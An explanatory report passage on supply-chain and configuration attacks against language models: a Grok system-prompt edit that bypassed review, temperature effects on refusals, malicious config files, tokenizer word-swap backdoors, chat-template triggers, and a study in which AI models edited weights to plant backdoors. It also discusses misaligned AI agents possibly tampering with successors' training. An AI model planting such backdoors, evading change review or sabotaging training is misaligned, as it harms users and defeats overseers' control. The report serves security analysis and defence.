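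xAI reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) confirms, and by Thursday 15 May the replies seemed to have stopped. The company said that someone had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes, and announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
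- It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock, to catch what automatic systems missed.

Users had found an earlier change of this kind in February 2025, an instruction for Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

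Grok's instructions went wrong again in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to other code, which had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). This seems to have been an accident, but it also tested the new measures. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found that a sentence xAI blamed for the behaviour had never appeared in its published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, so the public could be reviewing different instructions from the ones Grok was running.

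Even someone authorised to write a prompt has limited control over how the model responds. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and still only predict the next word. But someone who edits a live prompt can see the effect within minutes and try again, which a data poisoner can't do.

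### What a change of temperature does

Numerical settings give an attacker less control than prompts do. The most familiar of them is the sampling temperature. The model gives every possible next word a score s, and the software uses the temperature to turn the scores into probabilities:

> probability of word i = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

where T now stands for the temperature and the sum runs over all the words. Suppose that only three words are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

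| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At a temperature of 2, the lowest-scoring word is about twice as likely as before. In an answer with 20 such choices, the software would pick it about four times instead of twice. The model then uses each odd word to predict the words that follow, so mistakes can build up. As the temperature approaches zero, the software almost always picks the word with the highest score.

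The same temperature applies to every word of every answer, whatever the customer asked, and it never changes which word has the highest score. An attacker who raises it can make a chatbot ramble and become unreliable, but can't make it treat one kettle company differently from another. Somebody would have to add a backdoor to the surrounding software, in the form of a condition that raises the temperature only when a trigger appears.

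Some services also let operators add a fixed bonus to the scores of chosen words, which comes closer to what the kettle company wants. If the third word in the example is the company's name, a bonus of 1 raises its probability at a temperature of 1 from 0.09 to 0.21. The bonus applies to every word the model generates, but it has a noticeable effect only where the name was already a plausible next word. A large bonus would insert the name into unrelated sentences, and even a well-chosen one can't make the rest of the answer favourable.

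Changing the temperature can also affect safety, although less than one might expect. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, running each request five times at each of four temperatures. Another model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

Higher temperatures made refusals less predictable. An average of 8% of requests received different labels across the five runs at a temperature of 0, compared with 19% at a temperature of 1. But the models complied fully with only 3.0% of requests at a temperature of 1, the lowest rate of the four. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become too incoherent to count as help.

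An attacker who raised the temperature to get more harmful answers might get fewer, at least on these models. The greater variation could still help someone who repeats a request until the model gives a harmful answer. Some of the variation comes from how the answers were classified, since two judging models agreed on only 89% of the labels.

### Configuration files that point elsewhere

A model's configuration file holds settings such as its number of layers, and may also name other files or repositories to load. These references can matter more than the numbers, because an attacker who changes the one line naming the repository that supplies the weights may make the user's program load a completely different model.

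Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for configuration files that might be dangerous. Simple rules flagged 13,091 repositories for references to files, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for references to other repositories.

Nearly all of these were probably harmless. The team examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a tool based on a language model, then checked them by hand, and only two still looked risky. Both referred to unknown repositories. One belonged to an account with "Worm" in its name, so it may have been a demonstration by security researchers. Two cases are too few to estimate how common malicious configuration files are, but the result shows that searching only for suspicious words would give reviewers far more false alarms than real threats.

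None of the three categories covers a harmful numerical value. A temperature of 2 contains no web address or file name, and some operators might choose it for creative writing.

### Swapping words in the tokenizer

The tokenizer gives each token a number, which the model uses to look up what it has learned about the token. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes this numbering without changing the weights. The team tested the attack on nine language models and three tasks: judging whether a text is positive, finding names in a text, and translation.

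One version swaps the numbers of two words. If the words are "popular" and "unpopular", the model receives the number for "popular" when it is given a sentence about an unpopular president. In the team's example, a model that classifies tone then labelled the sentence positive, and a translation model gave it the opposite meaning in Chinese. The other version inserts an extra token next to a chosen word, which in one example stopped a model from recognising Joe Biden's name.

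The attacker must be able to examine the model and publish a changed copy, but doesn't need the model's training data. As with the template backdoor, the victim must also install that copy.

A swap affects both words, so texts that contain "popular" now reach the model with "unpopular" in its place. An operator who tests with ordinary sentences containing either word could notice the change, whereas a rare trigger in a template might go unnoticed for years.

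In a chatbot, a swap would have an effect that the three tasks don't show, because the tokenizer also turns the model's output back into words. Suppose the kettle company's name and a more respected rival's name are each a single token, and the company swaps their numbers. When a customer asks about the company, the model receives the rival's number and describes the rival, but the tokenizer prints the company's name in the answer, so the two companies in effect exchange reputations. Most company names consist of several tokens, which would complicate this, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it.

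The work dates from before most people used chatbots, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists tokenizer manipulation and hidden prompt templates among supply-chain weaknesses.

### What file comparison and change review would catch

Unlike weights, most of these parts are short enough for people to read. An operator can find every difference between a downloaded template or tokenizer and the developer's original by comparing them line by line. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this for templates.

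It is hard to decide which differences matter, because many organisations adjust templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions or safety rules. A simple comparison flags all of these changes. Fogel and colleagues therefore also suggest looking for a suspicious pattern, in which a condition that checks the customer's words is followed by an added instruction. They say this would have caught their own altered files, but that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether templates were malicious, and it caught only a small share of their malicious templates.

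The 180,000 GGUF repositories contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so most must share a template with another repository. A platform could review the common templates once and give rare ones more attention, but nobody seems to have tested how well this would work.

File comparison protects someone who installs a model from an outside source. Change review, in which a second person approves each edit before it takes effect, provides the equivalent protection for a system that is already running.

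| Change | Comparison with a trusted copy | Review before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Altered template or tokenizer in a downloaded model | Shows the difference, if the user has the original | Helps only if the operator reviews new downloads too |
| An employee edits the live system prompt | Shows the difference afterwards | Stops the edit, unless the employee can bypass the review |
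| A code update brings back old instructions | Shows the difference only if it covers the full text sent to the model | May miss it, because nobody has edited the current prompt |
| Someone raises the temperature | Shows the new value | Works if the review covers settings as well as text |

Signing can protect these files as well as the weights, but only if the signature covers the whole package.

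The Grok cases show why it matters where an operator checks the prompt. In May, xAI had a review process that someone could bypass. In July, the published prompts didn't contain the instruction that xAI later blamed. Recording the complete text that reaches the model and automatically comparing it with the approved version would be harder to bypass, and would also have revealed the old instructions. With a template backdoor, that record would look normal until a customer used the trigger, so the operator also has to inspect the template.

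Neither comparison nor review helps customers if the operator wants the change. A shop that takes money from the kettle company can write the recommendation into its own system prompt and approve it through the proper process. Customers could find out only if the shop published its prompt, or if someone noticed how often the chatbot recommends the same kettle.

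## The expertise and cost of each route

A backdoor in a chat template takes fewer than ten lines of code, but it does nothing until someone installs the file that contains it. How easy such an attack is depends on which step is considered. An attacker has to get access to something they can change, understand the model well enough to know what to change, pay for any computing power, and check that the change worked.

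A route can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another. If the kettle company publishes web pages, access costs it almost nothing, but it can't check the result until a developer releases a model. If it bribes an engineer who runs the training, it can check the result easily, but the bribe is expensive.

In the table, M marks an entry that rests on at least one measurement and J marks an entry that rests on judgement.

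| Route | Getting access | Understanding the model | Computing power | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing text | Open to anyone (J); about one comment in 750 would reach a training set (M, in a simulation) | Little (J) | None to publish (J) | Only after release (J) |
| Supplying fine-tuning data | A contract or a job (J) | Little (J); a few dozen examples can be enough (M) | None to supply (J) | On a stand-in model (J) |
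| Running training | Control of the run, or an open model to retrain and republish (J) | Ordinary training skills (J) | 12 to 13 GiB of graphics memory to fine-tune 0.5 billion weights (M) | Directly, with retries (J) |
| Editing weights | Write access, or a victim who installs the altered copy (J) | High by hand (J); a language model supplied it for small targets (M) | A minute to about an hour (M) | Directly (J) |
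| Altering the architecture | A victim who runs the attacker's code or model graph (J) | Moderate (J); most of one team's designs took 22 lines or fewer (M) | Little (J) | Directly (J) |
| Changing a template or setting | A victim who installs the file, or access to a live system (J) | Low (J); fewer than ten lines (M) | None (J) | Directly, within minutes (J) |

The entries on understanding are the weakest, because a count of lines of code doesn't measure how much the author had to know. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gave beginners a budget and recorded how far they got on each route.

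Price estimates for access are also scarce. Researchers looked up the cost of expired image domains and put it at $60 a year, but nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for bribing an engineer or buying a popular account on a model-sharing site.

Computing costs are easier to estimate. A common rule of thumb is

> operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² operations. If a graphics processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 14,000 processor-hours and costs about $28,000. Fine-tuning a model with 0.5 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 75 seconds on the same processor, and costs less than five cents. Real runs use the hardware less efficiently, but the gap between the two costs is so large that this hardly matters.

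When an outsider poisons the data, the developer still pays for the expensive training run, and the attacker would have to pay only for practice runs. High training costs also help other attackers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that these costs encourage people to share and reuse models, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can affect many users.

### Asking a language model to write the backdoor

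Of the six routes, weight editing has probably required the most specialist knowledge. Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning*, the first of three articles for the security firm Synacktiv, considers an attacker who can download an open model with 7 to 12 billion weights but can't afford to retrain it. Trodet spends the whole first article explaining how such a model represents concepts and where it recalls facts, before any editing starts. Trodet planned to finish the series with a complete poisoning tool, which would take much less knowledge to run than to build.

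A general-purpose language model might replace both the specialist and the tool. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and change another network's weights on request, which they called weight-space programming. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, they reported that Astra raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights.

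*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether language models could use the same ability to plant backdoors. The researchers gave five models, the "editors", a target network's weights and a plain-language description of the desired behaviour. Each editor returned altered weights, which the researchers tested without telling the editor the result.

The editor received no examples of the task and couldn't run the target model or compute gradients. It could look at the language model's vocabulary and, for the two image classifiers, consult public reference material.

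The three targets were a handwritten-digit classifier with about 235,000 weights, a ResNet-18 image classifier for CIFAR-10 with about 11 million, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 494 million. The researchers had fine-tuned the Qwen model to sort news articles into four categories. The trigger was a white patch in the corner of an image or an ordinary word at the end of an article. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

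| Editor | Digits | CIFAR-10 pictures | News articles (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6%, 95.0% | 1.3%, 92.0% | 0.9%, 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100%, 95.0% | 100%, 90.5% | 100%, 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100%, 95.0% | 100%, 83.5% | 0.9%, 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100%, 95.0% | 100%, 85.8% | 0.9%, 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100%, 95.0% | 100%, 69.5% | 3.5%, 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100%, 95.0% | 1.3%, 91.6% | 1.0%, 94.8% |
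| Poisoned fine-tuning, for comparison | 99.8%, 95.2% | 94.6%, 90.7% | 100%, 94.0% |

All five editors planted the backdoor in the digit classifier, and Astra did it by changing six weights. Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. In the Qwen model, it changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. The edited model put all 1,710 triggered articles in the attacker's category. Its accuracy on the 7,600 clean test articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a net loss of 22 correct answers.

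Astra also edited two other versions of the Qwen model, one not fine-tuned on news and one that the researchers had fine-tuned by a cheaper method. The attack success rate was 100% on both, with changes to 0.07% and 0.11% of the weights.

Bigger edits weren't more effective. Hy4 changed more than 11 million of Qwen's weights and achieved nothing. Small edits could still cause unwanted errors. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, DeepSeek's model changed the fewest weights of any successful editor, but the edited classifier put 24% of ordinary pictures from other categories into the attacker's category.

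Wang and colleagues also compared the edits with poisoned fine-tuning, which had the same attack success rate on Qwen and slightly lower clean accuracy. They measured fine-tuning's graphics memory use but had no matching figure for the edits, so their results don't show that asking a language model to make the edits is cheaper. Running Astra on a long editing job may well cost more than a few minutes of fine-tuning.

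### Does the attacker still need a specialist?

For these three targets, an attacker who already had write access would not have needed to know the mathematics behind ROME or handcrafted neurons, whereas the teams that developed earlier editing attacks had to design a method first.

This experiment is far from demonstrating a backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Qwen2.5-0.5B is tiny by current standards, and the researchers tested only its choice among four labels, not what it would write. The evidence also comes from a single preprint, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

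Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the editing attempts, so they can't say how often a new request would succeed or how often an editor would refuse. Even if Astra failed on half of all requests, it would still succeed on three targets in a row one time in eight.

The trigger's position may matter too, because it always came at the end of the article, just before the fixed wording that asked for a category. GPT-5.6 Sol's notes on its own attempt suggest that a model could recognise the trigger partly by its position, although the researchers didn't confirm this. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its editors had sixteen examples and could run the target up to fifty times, but their edits still failed to carry over to other wordings of the prompt. That matters for the kettle company,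 which can't choose how its customers phrase their questions.

But the experiment was harder than a real attack in one respect. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it as often as they like, report the failures to the editor and ask for another attempt. The researchers ruled this out to learn what an editor could do from the weights alone.

An attacker would need to run those tests. Of the 15 edits in the table, ten reached a 100% attack success rate, and only seven of those lost less than two points of clean accuracy. The other eight edits would have been useless or fairly easy to notice. For a classifier, a beginner could sort the good edits from the bad with a public dataset and a short program. Testing a chatbot altered to praise one company would take much more work.

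The editor's explanation is a poor substitute for testing. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as text and asked what they had learned to recognise. The model did some accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers, but it relied on its memory of famous datasets to interpret what the classifiers recognised. It mistook fast-food classifiers for CIFAR-10 classifiers. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network performed worse than chance, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Ahmed didn't test Astra or any editing, so the result doesn't contradict the backdoor study, but it suggests that a language model can confidently describe a network without having worked out how the network functions.

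Results from broader tests of editing are less impressive than Astra's three successes. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks, with strict limits on running the networks. A score of 1 is perfect, and an edit loses a fifth of its score if it lowers performance on other tasks by 10%. On repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine of thirteen it attempted. No editor came close to matching a fix computed with gradients when repairing a language model.

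The benchmark left out Astra. The benchmark's scores are lower bounds because any run that the automatic checks flagged counted as zero until somebody reviewed it. Repair may also be harder than planting a backdoor. To stop a language model from flattering its users, an editor has to change its answers to a huge range of questions, while a backdoor adds one response to one unusual input. Marasini and colleagues didn't compare the two tasks.

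Some specialists already use language models as assistants. Wang and colleagues describe Lazarus, a Microsoft Research method that repurposes a few idle neurons in an AI agent for a malicious task. A coding agent helped discover the central idea, but the method is a specialised procedure. For now, helping specialists may matter more for attacks on large models than answering requests from complete beginners.

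The attacker also depends on whoever runs the editor. Astra runs on servers that OpenAI controls, so OpenAI can refuse a request or keep a record of it. Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Hy4, whose developers are known for publishing model weights, all failed on the Qwen model. If a freely downloadable model can eventually do what Astra did, attackers will be able to run the editor themselves.

### Who could attempt which route

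Estimates of who would carry out such attacks rest almost entirely on judgement. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, give the most detailed account, which covers attacks on the most advanced AI systems.

| Attacker | Their assessment | Expected way in | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Most likely | Network intrusion, recruited insiders, the supply chain | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
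| Insiders | Moderately likely | Their own access to training systems and data | Criminal prosecution |
| Terrorist groups | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed | Poisoned public datasets | Small budgets and limited skill |
| Misaligned AI agents | A possibility for the near future | Access they receive as research or coding assistants | The abilities of current models |
| Criminals after money | Not a leading concern | Not discussed | Low profit for the effort |

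States come first because they have a motive, money, skilled staff and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They can also pay for access nobody else could get, for example by placing a recruit inside an AI company.

Banerjee and Aarne worry especially about insiders who are executives, because they can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Executives don't have to know how to edit weights, because they can tell someone else to do it or approve a change that others would have to hide. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and the training runs.

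Banerjee and Aarne expect criminals to earn less from attacking a model than from ransomware or stolen data, and they think the technical effort is too great for that return. They consider one way to make money, in which an attacker biases a model that financial firms use and buys the favoured shares in advance. But the attacker couldn't predict how much the model would influence trades, would have to time the purchases well, and might attract regulators' attention.

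Cheaper expertise affects only one part of this argument. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, start from the assumption that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost:

> expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost of the attack − expected penalty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor would earn the kettle company $50,000 and has a 10% chance of working, so the expected gain is $5,000. If the company has to hire a specialist for $20,000, the attack loses money on average. If a language model can do the work for $500, the attack makes $4,500 on average, before penalties. But if the chance of success is only 0.5%, because hardly anyone installs the altered model, the expected gain is $250 and even the $500 attack loses money on average.

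Changing a template already takes little effort, and the results with Astra suggest that some weight edits could become easy too. So for models that people download, the claim that criminals lack the skill looks weak. The claim that these attacks bring low returns is stronger, but it doesn't hold in every case. Experimental backdoors have made AI agents leak private information and dummy card details, and criminals know how to sell real data of this kind.

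Even then, a criminal has the simpler option of putting ordinary malicious code in the model file. Trodet mentions models on Hugging Face with such code, which could open a hidden connection to the attacker as soon as somebody loaded the file. Anyone who can persuade a victim to install a model might prefer this, since it gives control of the whole computer. A backdoor in the model's behaviour makes more sense when scanners would catch the malicious code, or when the attacker wants to influence answers for a long time.

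Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. Banerjee and Aarne deliberately leave out models behind the frontier, while the template attacks and Astra's edits targeted open models that anyone can alter at home. A terrorist group could change a template as easily as the kettle company could, but the change wouldn't reach the millions of people who use a leading commercial chatbot.

The report also cites Pliny's supposed backdoor in DeepSeek R1 as the work of one person acting alone, which fits badly with the claim that attacks take great technical sophistication. If that account is right, at least one route to a major model needed little money or organisation. But the account is disputed, and the report would lose its main real-world case if it turned out to be wrong.

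Misaligned AI agents, those with goals their developers didn't intend, might one day tamper with the training of their successors. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to do this. Astra's edits show that a model can have some of the technical skill needed, but Astra was following instructions and the researchers gave it the weights.

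### What practitioners have met and what they fear

Surveys give a rough check on these judgements, although the most detailed are several years old. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, and 24 of them (17.3%) said somebody had got around one of their AI systems.

The researchers found that only five of the descriptions concerned attacks on machine learning itself. Two were cases of poisoning and three involved misleading inputs, though in two of those three the respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. Six other replies described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems such as theft of computing power, and nine were too vague to classify.

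The one detailed case of poisoning required no technical skill or understanding of the model. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt that automation threatened their jobs, so they delayed or sabotaged the work. They fit the description of an insider with a grievance, but their access came from a supplier's contract.

Respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. Others doubted that anyone would bother. Neither answer accounts for the resentful labellers, who already had access and a motive.

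When asked about their security worries in general, people still named poisoning more often than any other attack on machine learning, with seven mentions against three for misleading inputs. But 35 answers concerned ordinary security problems such as access control. The survey's detailed questions covered only poisoning, backdoors, misleading inputs, model theft and leaks about training data, so the survey didn't measure how much people worried about altered architectures or templates.

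*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the means to detect or respond to attacks on their models.

In the larger survey, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran in 2023 with 271 practitioners, outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases and the model itself in 7.7%. Direct access seems rare, but many companies take in material from elsewhere. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 10% still got more than three quarters of it from public sources.

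Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that somebody else had built. Attackers who build malicious models, edit weights or alter templates depend on this practice, which was far more common than using open training data. The figure doesn't show how many of those models came from strangers or how carefully respondents checked them.

Grosse and colleagues also found that researchers tended to assume too much access. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but few companies use enough public data to make that possible. Attacks that need only a few hundred documents, or none, are much more realistic for the companies in the survey.

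No survey of similar size seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the numbers predate most companies' use of AI agents. The closest recent evidence is *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), an account of a meeting on the security of government software suppliers. Participants discussed poisoned language models and saw value in a list of the data behind each model, similar to the lists of components that some software suppliers already provide.
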